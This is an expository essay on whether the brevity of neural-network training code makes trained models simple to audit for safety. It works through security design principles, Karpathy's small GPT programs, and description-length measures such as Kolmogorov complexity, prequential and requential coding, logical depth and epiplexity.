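# Whether a short training program makes a trained neural network simple

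## The claim that a short training program makes a model simple

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. It combines its input with these weights, mostly by multiplying and adding, to produce an output, such as a label for a photograph, a move in a board game or the next word of a text. A training program starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The finished model, which companies test, sell and run, is the network with its final weights.

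The program that trains a neural network can fit on a few screens, while the network's weights number in the millions or billions. One view is that the model must be simple because a short, readable program made it, so someone could find out whether it is safe to use by checking the program and not the weights. The opposing view is that most of the model's complexity comes from the training data, the computation and the accidents of a particular run, so reading the program reveals little about whether the model is safe. The dispute is about assurance, which means justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system has a stated property. The answer greatly affects how much work assurance takes, because a competent programmer can read a few hundred lines of code in an afternoon, but nobody can read a billion weights that way.

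### Why security engineers want small mechanisms

The preference for simplicity in computer security comes from a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting the information stored in computers. The first of its eight design principles is economy of mechanism: keep the design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this was especially important for protection mechanisms because their defects are hard to notice. Users discover most software defects when something they wanted to do fails, but they don't normally try to read files they have no right to, so they won't run into a defect that lets an outsider read a protected file. Finding it requires reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware. Small designs are valuable because this kind of inspection only succeeds on them.

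InformIT's *Design Principles for Security Mechanisms*, a textbook chapter, adds that a simple design has fewer places where one component relies on another to have made certain checks. Its example is sendmail, a mail-delivery program whose administrators wrote settings in a text file. A compiler converted the text into a binary file, which sendmail read. The compiler checked that each setting had the right form, and sendmail did not check again. If the compiler accepted a user name, "daemon", where sendmail expected a user number, sendmail would try to read the word as a number, get zero, and deliver mail with the unlimited powers of user zero, the administrator account. An inspector who read only the text file would have seen a harmless line. The hazard arose in the steps between the readable source and the running system, and training a model also turns readable source into a running system,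 through a vastly longer process.

Ordinary software has not followed the 1975 advice. Smith (2012), a security textbook author who reviewed how the list had fared, counted economy of mechanism among the principles that practitioners had abandoned. He argued that there is no real market for simplicity because companies make their money by selling improvements, each of which adds complexity, and he found much the same pattern in free software. The code behind neural networks seems to be an exception if the trained weights are ignored. Napkin Math's *Neural Network From Scratch*, a tutorial for programmers, repeats an account by Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, in which 500 lines written with the machine-learning library TensorFlow outperformed the roughly 500,000 lines that had run Google Translate. Measured in lines of code, that is a thousandfold gain in economy of mechanism, but this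 measure excludes the trained weights, without which the 500 lines could not have replaced the older code.

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applied the old principles to machine learning one at a time. On economy of mechanism, he argued that simple defences are often hard to find because many of the security problems come from the learning methods themselves. Those methods rely on the assumption that a model's inputs in use will be like its inputs in training, and an attacker deliberately picks inputs that break the assumption. Fixing this means changing the methods, which is more work than adding a small safeguard. He still thought the principle applied. His main example is adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading inputs to the training examples and can beat many elaborate defences when done with attention to detail. He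 had also seen the principle at work in CleverHans, a library of attacks for testing models, where anything less than a simple, clear interface often led to incorrect implementations.

Papernot wants the defence mechanism to be small. His reasoning doesn't depend on the length of the training code as a whole, and his own example gives a reason to hesitate before relying on that length. Adversarial training often produces models on which the usual attack fails because their gradients no longer give it useful directions, an effect called gradient masking. An attacker can still craft misleading inputs on a different model and transfer them, and these do more damage. The defence looks sound and simple in the code, and researchers found the weakness by attacking the trained models. For models that keep learning while in use, Papernot also suggests testing the model itself, by comparing each updated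 version with the current one on held-out data and discarding the update if performance has shifted too much.

### How training works

Napkin Math uses about the smallest possible example, a network that should output how dark a grey picture of four pixels is overall. Each pixel is a number from 0 (white) to 1 (black). The network has four weights, one per pixel. It multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the products. Engineers call this plan of which numbers to combine, and in what order, the architecture. With random starting weights of 0.98, 0.4, 0.86 and −0.08, the network outputs 0.684 for the picture (0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7). The right answer is the average of the pixels, 0.45.

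To improve the weights, the program needs a measure of how wrong the output is. The loss is a single number that grows with the error. Here it is the squared difference, (0.684 − 0.45)², or about 0.055. Then the program works out which way to move each weight. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. For a squared error, calculus gives the slope as 2 × (output − target) × pixel, so the fourth weight has a slope of 2 × 0.234 × 0.7, about 0.33. A gradient step moves every weight a little way against its slope:

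new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that the programmer chooses to keep the step from overshooting. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fourth weight goes from −0.08 to about −0.113, the other three weights change by the same rule, and the output for this picture falls from 0.684 to 0.640. The output is now closer to 0.45 but still far from it, so the program repeats the step.

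The tutorial's program uses a thousand random pictures and averages the loss over all of them before each step. After 100 passes through the pictures, the weights are roughly 0.33, 0.23, 0.31 and 0.14. After 300, they are 0.2522, 0.2496, 0.2518 and 0.2465, and the output for the example picture is 0.4485. Four weights of exactly 0.25 would compute the average. The information that the model should compute an average came from the targets, not from the training step, and the same step would have led to other weights with other targets.

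Large networks train in the same way, with some additions. They stack many layers of weights and put a simple bending function between the layers, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero, because without it the whole stack could only compute weighted sums. Their datasets are too big to average over at every step, so the program takes a small group of examples, a batch, each time. The starting weights and the order of the examples come from a pseudorandom generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from one short number, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence again. Without the bookkeeping, the loop looks like this:

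```
fix the random seed
weights = small random numbers
shuffle the training data
repeat many times:
    batch       = the next few examples
    predictions = network(weights, batch inputs)
    loss        = average error of predictions against batch targets
    gradient    = slope of the loss for every weight
    weights     = weights − learning_rate × gradient
save the weights
```

For a language model, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and the usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the sum, and 0.01 adds 4.6. Training to reduce this loss therefore tends to move the weights towards values that give the training text a higher probability.

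The training code is the program that defines the architecture, the loss and the update rule, and runs the training loop. The training procedure consists of that code, the data, the seed, the settings (such as the learning rate) and the hardware.

### How short the code is

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and teacher, has published a series of deliberately small programs for training GPT models, the family of text-predicting networks behind ChatGPT. In the notes to *minGPT*, he comes close to the claim when he writes that GPT "is not a complicated model" and that about 300 lines of code is therefore appropriate. He explains that a sequence of numbers standing for tokens goes through a sequence of identical blocks, and a probability distribution over the next token comes out. He is describing the architecture as uncomplicated, which is useful to his readers because they want to learn how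 a GPT works.

*nanoGPT*, a faster rewrite, has a training loop and a model definition of about 300 lines each; *REPO · NANOGPT*, an outside guide to the code, lists them at roughly 336 and 330. These two files can reproduce the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, in about four days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The reproduced model has about 200,000 weights for every line of code.

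Karpathy released *nanochat* in October 2025. It covers every stage of building a chatbot: splitting text into tokens, training on general text, further training for conversation, evaluation, and a web page to chat on. At launch it had 8,304 lines of code in 44 files. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes it as mostly Python, with a little Rust for the tokenizer, and puts the price of training a basic model at about $100 for four hours on a rented machine.

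The extreme case is Karpathy's *microgpt*, from early 2026, a single file of 200 lines that trains a small GPT and generates text with it. The file includes its own code for computing gradients and for Adam, a refinement of the gradient step that adapts the step size for each weight. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) notes that it needs only Python's standard library. In the opening comment, Karpathy calls the file "the complete algorithm" and describes everything else as efficiency. The next few lines fix the random seed at 42 and load a list of documents, which are not included in the 200 lines.

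Except for microgpt, these programs depend on much larger libraries, mainly PyTorch, and the file that records nanochat's dependencies is itself 2,004 lines long. Karpathy also made the programs small on purpose. In the minGPT notes, he calls most of the GPT implementations then available "a bit sprawling". His counts are best read as showing how little code the method itself needs. A laboratory's real training code will be longer, probably much longer, because it has to spread one training run over thousands of processors and recover when some of them fail. It would still have to be enormously longer to approach the size of the weights.

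### An argument about understanding

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) present a careful version of the idea that people should look to the short code. They note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers understand the code and can teach it to students. Anyone who has the weights can compute any quantity inside the trained network, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, or why it picks one move over another in the board game Go.

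Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that understanding has so far always needed a compact description, and some skills don't have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any short set of rules leaves out a great deal that would still improve play. They think recognising everyday objects is like Go in this respect. Researchers had tried hard to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks made no sense to a human reader. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, which are compact. Their main conclusion is that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

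Lillicrap and Kording conclude that most of the information in a working model comes from the world, not from the short training program, and that the world is complicated and arguably can't be compressed. For example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No short principle yields facts like these, and a person knows many similar facts about thousands of other categories. Researchers also can't pass the data on to each other as they would an equation. Even if someone described every training image and its label aloud, the listener would not take in the whole.

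For their purpose this concession costs little. A scientist who wants to build variants of a learning system, or guess what a change to the learning rule would do, gets real leverage from the recipe, and the weights of one trained network are of little help with that. But Lillicrap and Kording are writing about understanding and do not discuss security. An assessor has a different need: to know whether this particular model will do something harmful, perhaps on an input that nobody has tried. On that point their evidence cuts the other way, since the people who fully understand the code are the same people who can't account for a single Go move. (Their gloom about reading trained networks dates from 2019, before much of the current research on the subject, so it may be too strong. That doesn't help the recipe, though. If reading the weights has become easier, there is less need for a substitute.)

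### From understanding to assurance

The step from "study the learning rule" to "check the learning rule and trust the model" needs some further premises. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. The training code is short enough to read.
2. The code, the data and the seed determine the weights.
3. What determines an object is where its properties should be checked.
4. So assurance can target the training procedure.

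Lillicrap and Kording supply the first premise and a loose form of the second. They assert neither the third nor the conclusion.

Karpathy's programs make premise 1 easy to grant, at least for small models. Premise 2 is close to a truism, since a program given the same inputs should produce the same result, provided the inputs include the settings and the hardware. But premise 1 is only about the code, and premise 2 also needs the data. A person who has read all of nanoGPT has not read OpenWebText, the collection of web pages that it trains on. The conclusion follows only if someone can check everything that premise 2 lists, and Lillicrap and Kording say that the code, which is the short part of that list, holds the least information.

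The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which has some appeal. Engineers check blueprints, and programmers read source code rather than the machine code compiled from it. Those habits work when a property of the source carries over to the product in a way that people can follow. In the sendmail case, the property failed to carry over across a single conversion step. A source can determine its product without revealing what the product is like, just as the inputs to a long calculation completely determine its result, yet a person reading them may have no idea what that result is.

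Still, the whole argument holds in some cases. An inspector with the training procedure could have vouched for the four-weight network without seeing its weights. Its average loss, plotted against the weights, is a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, where every weight is 0.25. Small enough gradient steps lead there from any start. The path is also predictable. Each pass shrinks the differences among the weights by about 1.7 percent, which is the learning rate of 0.1 times twice the pixel variance of 0.085, and the error that the four weights share shrinks much faster. The fourth weight started 0.62 below the mean of the four, so after 300 passes it should lie about 0.62 × 0.983³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0036 below 0.25, at 0.2464. In Napkin Math's run, it ended at 0.2465.

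The calculation also used the data, though (the spread of the pixel values and the fact that the targets were averages), and it relied on the loss being bowl-shaped. With nonlinear functions between layers, the loss can have many valleys. Gradient descent may not settle in the deepest one, and where it settles can depend on where it started. The calculation then no longer predicts the result of training, so an inspector needs some other kind of proof to establish anything from the procedure.

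A more modest conclusion than 4 is that checking the training procedure provides some of the assurance and checking the model provides the rest. This conclusion does not need premise 3 as a general rule. It needs only that some particular properties carry over from procedure to model, and the remaining task is to find out which ones do.

### Three meanings of "simple"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "simple", which can mean at least three things. An object may be short to describe, meaning a small amount of text specifies it exactly. It may be easy to predict, meaning someone who has the description can work out what the object will do with far less effort than running it would take. Or it may be feasible to inspect, meaning people can go through all of it and rule out the behaviour they are worried about. Saltzer and Schroeder call for short designs in their principle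 of economy of mechanism because inspection requires them.

For small objects, it hardly matters which meaning of "simple" one uses. The three tic-tac-toe rules take a few lines to write down, anyone can say what they will do in a given position, and a patient person could check them against every possible game. The four-weight network is just as easy to understand, because its weights are all near 0.25 and a reader can recognise them as an average.

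The different meanings of "simple" no longer go together once training uses real data. microgpt's 200 lines are short to describe and feasible to inspect, and a reader can say with some confidence that the training loop will lower the loss on whatever documents it gets. Predicting the text that the resulting model will generate is harder. One could call the model short to describe by pointing to the script that made it, but only by leaving out the documents, which add an amount of information that can be expressed in bits. That short description would also give an inspector only the script to read line by line, although it is the model's behaviour that is in doubt.

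The argument can therefore start with a true statement, that the code is simple in the sense that it is short and people can inspect it, and end by calling the model simple in a different sense. Someone who has carefully read nanoGPT's 600-odd lines and found no mistakes knows that the program will produce 124 million weights, that the loop pushed them towards predicting web text, and that the code contains no instruction to do anything else. They can't tell from the code whether the model will complete a certain sentence with a stranger's phone number, because that depends on what was in the web text and what the weights have kept of it.

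## How many bits the code, the data and the seed contribute

The Kolmogorov complexity of a file x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. A file of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A file of a million coin flips takes up the same space on a disk, but the shortest program that prints it is almost certainly about as long as the file. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can also read a second file, y, whose bits do not count toward the program's length.

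Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, because a program for one language can run in another if an interpreter comes with it. Nobody can compute K in general, since there is no way to tell in every case whether a shorter program that is still running will ever halt with the right output. People therefore use upper bounds on K(x), such as the length of any program that prints x.

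### Describing the weights with and without the data

Training supplies one such program for a set of weights. Take the training code, write the seed and the settings into it, and give it the training data to read. When it finishes, it prints the weights. So

K(weights | data) ≤ code + seed + c

where "code" and "seed" stand for their lengths in bits. The constant c covers the settings, the glue between the parts and any library that the programming language does not already include. For nanoGPT it would have to cover PyTorch, but the same library serves every model that anyone trains with it. The inequality also assumes that the program prints exactly the same weights every time. If the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently from run to run, the description needs extra bits to record the differences.

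If the data do not come free, the program has to contain them, and the most compressed copy possible takes K(data) bits. There is also a cruder program, which contains the finished weight file and prints it. The shortest program can't be longer than either of these, so

K(weights) ≤ min(weight file, code + K(data) + seed) + c

Only the second inequality bounds K(weights). People who call a model simple because a short program trained it are making a claim about K(weights), but they rely on the first inequality. The data term in the second inequality disappears when the program generates its own data, as in learning a board game through self-play.

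The seed adds very little to either bound. nanoGPT's 124 million weights start as random-looking numbers that fill 496 MB at 32 bits each, but the code and a 64-bit seed are enough to reproduce all of them. An untrained network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore far smaller than its file size.

Databases show why a short program is no guide to what the program produces. Suppose a hospital fills one with this script:

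```
for row in read("records.csv"):
    database.insert(row)
database.save()
```

The script is under 600 bits long, so K(database | records.csv) is under 600 bits plus a constant. This doesn't show that the database is simple, and checking the script doesn't reveal whether a certain patient's test results are in it. The same three lines would load ten records or ten million, genuine or forged. Checking the script is still worth the minute it takes, because the reader learns that it inserts every row in the file and adds no others.

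Importing a file into a database keeps every row, so K(database) is close to K(file). If a training run discards most of the information in its data, as it can, K(weights) is much smaller than K(data), which favours the claim. People can measure the difference.

### The sizes for one open model

Few developers publish everything needed to apply the second inequality. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) did so for the family of language models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), releasing the code, the data, the weights and many intermediate versions. The larger model has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 GB at 16 bits each. Its first and longest training phase used 5.5 trillion tokens of text.

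Compressed with gzip, a common file compressor, AI2's earlier collection *Dolma* takes up 5,334 GB for 3,084 billion tokens, or 1.73 bytes per token. At that rate, the 5.5 trillion tokens of that text would take up about 9.5 TB. This estimate is rough because the two collections split text into tokens differently and the newer one repeats some documents.

The code for nanochat is 8,304 lines long, or about 330 kB at 40 characters a line. The table's figure for Olmo 3's code is ten times that. This is a guess, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to affect the comparison.

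| Ingredient | Approximate size | Relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 8 bytes | negligible |
| Training code | 3,300 kB (assumed) | 1/19,000 |
| Weights, 16 bits each | 64 GB | 1 |
| Training text, gzipped | 9.5 TB | 150 |

"Code plus data" is therefore a far longer description of this model than the weights. A better compressor wouldn't change that. To fit the text into 64 GB, it would have to use less than 0.1 bits per token, which means predicting each next token with a typical probability of about 94 percent. Language models are among the best text compressors, and their predictions are much less accurate than this on ordinary text they have not seen. With gzip, the two descriptions would be equally long at a little over one token per weight, but Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per weight. The weights would be the longer description for a large network trained on a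 small text.

The developers' decisions add very few bits by comparison. Ettinger and colleagues ran each of the later training stages several times with different learning rates and other settings, and kept the best results. Recording which of a thousand candidate settings they chose would take 10 bits.

### Why the number of weights overstates the information

The 64 GB is still only an upper bound, because a weight file can be long simply from specifying details that don't affect what the network does. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Yue, 2021) illustrates this with a very inefficient training method, which draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits the training labels, and draws again if it doesn't. The first network that fits has a short description: the seed and the number of draws. If one random network in a million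 fits, the number of draws will be around a million, which takes about 20 bits to write down.

If a share p of random networks fits the data, recording the number of draws needed to find one that fits takes at most log₂(1/p) + 10 bits in more than 99.9 percent of cases. The formula does not contain the number of weights. If a network has many spare weights and most of their settings work equally well, p does not fall as the network grows, so the information needed to single out a working network does not rise. For any realistic task, p is far too small for the search to be practical. Bernstein and Yue's argument also describes a typical network among those that fit, so it applies to gradient descent only if gradient descent finds fairly typical ones.

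In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) develop a related idea for networks that people train in practice. In a textbook statistical model with d adjustable numbers and n examples, the best description of the examples takes about (d/2) × log n bits more than someone who already knew the true pattern would need. They prove, under some idealised assumptions about the data, that for these networks the learning coefficient replaces d/2. This coefficient is smaller when many different weight settings compute nearly the same thing.

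They then compared estimates of this coefficient with how far they could compress Pythia models, a family of open language models, before the loss rose by a set amount. The largest had 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimates tolerated less compression, as the theory predicts. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a network this large, so the test shows only that two estimates agree.

### Sending a model without sending its weights

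A prequential code gives a number of bits for a particular training run. It transmits a dataset, and with it the model, by coding each batch with the model trained on the batches before it. By a basic result of information theory, if the sender and receiver share a prediction that gives an outcome probability p, the sender can communicate that outcome in about log₂(1/p) bits. A label to which the network gave a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. This is the same −log p that training a language model reduces, measured in bits.

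*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes the procedure with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have a set of images, but only Alice has the labels.

1. Alice and Bob agree on the architecture, the update rule, the settings and the seed.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels without any prediction. With ten possible labels, each costs log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.
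3. Both train the network on that block. Because they share the seed, they get the same weights.
4. Alice codes the next block with the network's predictions, and Bob uses his identical copy to decode it.
5. They train on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

At the end, Bob can train on the full set and obtain Alice's final network, though she never sent him any weights. The total code length is the sum of the losses on each block, measured just before the network trained on it. A network that learns quickly from few examples gives a shorter code because its early predictions are better.

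Blier and Ollivier tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Without prediction, the 60,000 MNIST labels take 199 kbits (thousands of bits). The prequential code took 4.10 kbits, a ratio of 0.021, with a network that reached 99.5 percent accuracy on test images. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the total fell from 166 kbits to 45.3, a ratio of 0.27, at about 93 percent accuracy. After about 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, each new label took less than the 3.32 bits it would take without prediction, but the running total didn't fall below the total without prediction until about 5,000 labels.

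Writing out the weights of a CIFAR-10 network of similar accuracy at 32 bits each takes more than 428 million bits, or about 53 MB. The prequential message is 45.3 kbits, or under 6 kB, but Bob already had the images, so its length bounds a complexity conditional on them. The images take about 154 MB before compression, nearly three times as much as the weight file. As with Olmo 3, the message is this short only because the receiver already has most of the data.

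Random labels show that a trained network's complexity can change while the training code stays the same. Blier and Ollivier prove by counting that labels drawn at random can almost never be compressed by any method. There are so few short programs that fewer than one set of labels in a thousand can have a description more than about ten bits shorter than the plain list. Yet image networks can learn to reproduce random labels on their training images with 100 percent accuracy. Anyone who has the images, the network code and the weights of such a network can recover all the labels. For CIFAR-10, the weights must therefore contain about 166 kbits of information that is not in the images or the code. With the true labels, 45.3 kbits are enough to reconstruct a trained network.

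### The model's share of the message

The 45.3 kbits pay for two things, since Bob ends up with both the labels and the model. An obvious way to separate them is to work out what the labels would have cost if Bob had possessed the final model from the start, and subtract it. The difference is called the regret:

regret = prequential code length − code length of the same labels under the final model

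Blier and Ollivier interpreted this difference as the amount of information the trained weights contain about the data, but they had no proof. The message encodes only labels, with no part reserved for the weights.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, supply one, with conditions. Write θ for the weights, X for the images and Y for the labels, and let H be the average number of bits that it takes to specify something when the items after the bar are known. Their theorem is

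average regret ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y)

If the seed is fixed, the images and labels determine the weights, so the last term is zero. The average regret is then at least the average description length of the weights for someone who has the images but not the labels. If the seed varies, the last term is the variation that comes from the seed, and subtracting it leaves only the information about the labels.

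The description length here is the length of the most efficient code for the weights that this training procedure would produce from these images, under all the labellings that might have occurred. Nobody can write that code down for a real network, but the theorem bounds its length by the regret, which can be computed from an ordinary training run. The regret can't exceed the length of the whole message, which Blier and Ollivier measured at 45.3 kbits for CIFAR-10. That figure is therefore an upper limit on the model's share, though only a rough one, because the theorem is about averages and they report one run.

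The theorem requires the final model to fit the training labels well, giving them at least as high a probability as someone could assign by working backwards from the weights. Yang and colleagues point out that this condition fails if the network has learned too little, or if it has memorised so strongly that the weights nearly identify the labels. The second exception is awkward for security, because an assessor would particularly want to measure a model that has memorised its data.

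There is no direct way to check the condition. Yang and colleagues instead tested whether the regret behaves as a measure of complexity should, using 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories. The regret closely tracked the gap between training and test performance, with correlations of about 0.92 on CIFAR-10. Three badly undertrained networks on CIFAR-100 had a negative regret, which can't be a bound on any description length. All of the networks were image classifiers, so the result has not been tested on language models.

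### Coding only what the model learns

The prequential code works poorly for language models because the text is both the input and the thing to predict, so the message has to encode all of it, including names, dates and turns of phrase that no model could have predicted. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected length into the unpredictable part of the data and the part due to the model's errors. The unpredictable part keeps growing with every batch, even after the model has stopped learning. If a model were trained on coin flips, the code would grow by one bit per flip indefinitely, even though there is nothing to learn.

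Their test case has 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens. At 32 bits per weight, the file is 400 MB. Current methods can round each weight to about 4 bits and keep the model working nearly as well, which would reduce the file to 50 MB. The prequential code was larger than the 400 MB file. The code reaches 400 MB at an average loss of 1.6 bits per token, and small language models have a higher loss than that on web text with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

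Rounding has the opposite weakness, because it counts the same number of bits for every weight, whether or not the weight holds any information. At 4 bits each, nanoGPT's untrained weights would take 62 MB, even though a seed and some code reproduce them exactly.

Qiu and colleagues' alternative, the requential code, transmits a model by replaying a training run on samples that the model generates itself. It uses two networks. The student is the one that Alice wants to send. The teacher trains on real data, stays on Alice's side and runs slightly ahead. Each step goes as follows:

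1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. Bob has the same student and the same seed, so he can generate the same list.
2. Alice uses the teacher to choose one candidate, by a rule that makes the chosen batch statistically the same as one generated by the teacher.
3. She sends Bob its number.
4. Both train their copy of the student on that batch, and Alice trains the teacher on more real data.

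Bob never receives the teacher or any real text. The message is a list of numbers, and the bits needed for each roughly equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. This is the average of log₂(teacher's probability / student's probability) over samples the teacher would generate. It is zero if the two networks assign the same probabilities.

Suppose the next word can only be "yes" or "no". The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives 0.8 and 0.2. A prequential code uses the student's predictions to send one particular word, which takes 1 bit. A requential code takes only about as many bits as the divergence, which is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. It saves the other 0.72 bits, which are the teacher's uncertainty about the word, because Bob can use any word drawn with the teacher's probabilities. Each message also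 has a small overhead, which is negligible when a batch holds hundreds of thousands of tokens.

With 100 million weights, the requential code was shorter than the 50 MB file on all three datasets that Qiu and colleagues tried, and much shorter on the image dataset and one of the two text datasets. Fifty megabytes spread over 2 billion tokens is 0.2 bits per token, so the student gained very little information from each one. Qiu and colleagues use the same measurement to estimate epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

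The reported code length is around 1 bit per weight for compute-optimal language models, which are trained on about 20 tokens per weight to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The number of bits per weight falls as the models grow.

They also compared models of different sizes at equal loss. On web text, with models ranging from tens of millions of weights to a billion, the larger the model, the fewer bits it took to reach the smallest model's final loss. Larger models learn more from each sample, so Alice needs to correct them less. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation larger models use while coding, and Qiu and colleagues think smaller models might compress further if they were also given more computation. Even so, the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity if adding weights can make a model of the same quality shorter to describe.

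### What the short code leaves out

The requential code reproduces the student exactly, but the student is a distilled model, trained to imitate another model's output. If a company wants to know the complexity of a model it has already trained in the usual way, it can use that model as the teacher and code a student that resembles it. But the code length then establishes nothing certain about the original weights. A student can closely match the original's average loss and still lack a rare behaviour, such as completing one sentence with a stranger's phone number, because such behaviours barely affect the average. The method therefore gives good evidence of how little information a model of a certain quality needs, but weaker evidence about a particular model that somebody is about to deploy.

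Nobody sends models this way in practice, because finding the right candidate takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate the length of the message by running teacher and student side by side, which takes a little over twice the computation of ordinary training. Bob could decode the message in practice, but he would have to repeat the student's whole training run. The code length may also be too high, since it includes things that the student learned early and later forgot.

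A small number of bits can greatly change a model's behaviour. Urdshals and colleagues cite an experiment with RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, in which adjusting only 200 numbers adapted it to a new task with about 90 percent of the performance achieved by adjusting every weight. At 32 bits each, those numbers take 800 bytes. So even when a model has a very short description, an addition too small to notice in its total size could alter the model in ways an assessor would care about.

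Networks are nevertheless much simpler than their weight counts suggest. At 1 bit per weight, a compute-optimal model with a billion weights comes to 125 MB, compared with 4 GB at full precision. As a program with 40 characters a line, 125 MB would still be about three million lines long, nearly 5,000 times the length of nanoGPT's two main files. Nobody audits a program that long by reading it. These lines would also be unreadable, because they would consist of the numbers Alice sent, and to find out which text a number refers to, a reader would have to replay all the training before it.

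## Why a short program can produce a result nobody can predict

Bob can't do much with the short message in a requential code until he has repeated the student's whole training run. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include that work, because it measures a program's length, not its running time. So a model's shortest description could be tiny, yet there might be no quick way to find out what the model does.

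In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the work that Kolmogorov complexity leaves out. An object's logical depth is the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. The full definition uses the fastest program within a few bits of the shortest, because otherwise a tiny difference in length could change the depth enormously. A million zeros and a million coin flips have very different Kolmogorov complexities, but both are shallow because their shortest programs finish quickly. An object is deep if every short description of it takes a long time to run. A transcript from Complexity Explorer, an online teaching project, describes such objects as "containing internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history".

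Bennett also rejected computational universality, the ability to run any program, as a definition of complexity. It does not distinguish a system that can produce complex behaviour from one that has already done so. The same distinction applies to training. The code and the random starting weights can produce a complex model. The trained weights are the model they produced, and someone who reads only the code does not see it.

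Depth is hard to establish for a particular object, because somebody may yet find a short program that produces it quickly. The concept of depth explains how an object can have a short description and still be unpredictable, but it doesn't prove that this happens with neural networks.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a tool that can read any program and always report correctly what it will do. The theorem covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No method can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

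No tool can always determine whether a program will print a certain phone number. Suppose one could. Take any program, P, and write a new one that runs P with its output switched off and then prints the number. The new program prints the number if and only if P eventually stops. The tool could therefore determine whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

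People can still prove things about particular programs, and a tool can be useful if its users accept "don't know" as an answer. For neural networks, the obstacle is mainly the amount of computation, not the theorem. A training run with a fixed number of steps always stops, and a network that takes inputs of a fixed size has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could run the training, try every input and write down the results. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels square with three colour values from 0 to 255 per pixel, that would mean trying about 10^7,398 inputs. A useful account of predictability therefore has to include how much computation the person predicting can use.

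### Output that looks random

In cryptography, a pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer sequence of n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k, such as k² or k³. Trying every seed is not efficient, because each extra bit doubles the number of seeds. A 256-bit seed has about 10^77 possible values.

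Nobody has proved that such generators exist. Cryptographers believe they do because they know of functions, called one-way functions, that seem easy to compute and very hard to reverse, and from which they can build generators. The code can be short. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of JAX, a machine-learning library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

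Finzi and colleagues use the idea of a limited observer to divide the information in data into two parts. The observer may only use programs that finish within T steps. Each program P assigns probabilities to the possible datasets, and the observer picks the one that makes this sum smallest:

length of P + average of log₂(1 / probability that P gives the data)

The first term is the size of the observer's model in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to specify the data given that model. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, or extractable structure, and the second is its time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable. A sequence of n coin flips has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits and almost no epiplexity, since the best model gives every bit a probability of one half. An alternating sequence, such as 010101 and so on, has very little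 of either.

They then prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator is almost as bad as coin flips for any polynomial-time observer:

n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c

epiplexity ≤ c + nε

Here c is a constant and ε is the largest advantage an efficient test can have over guessing, which is negligible for a good generator. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits, the observer faces nearly a million bits of unpredictable data with hardly any structure to learn. These numbers are only an illustration, because the theorem concerns what happens as seeds get longer. The Kolmogorov complexity of the same output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator.

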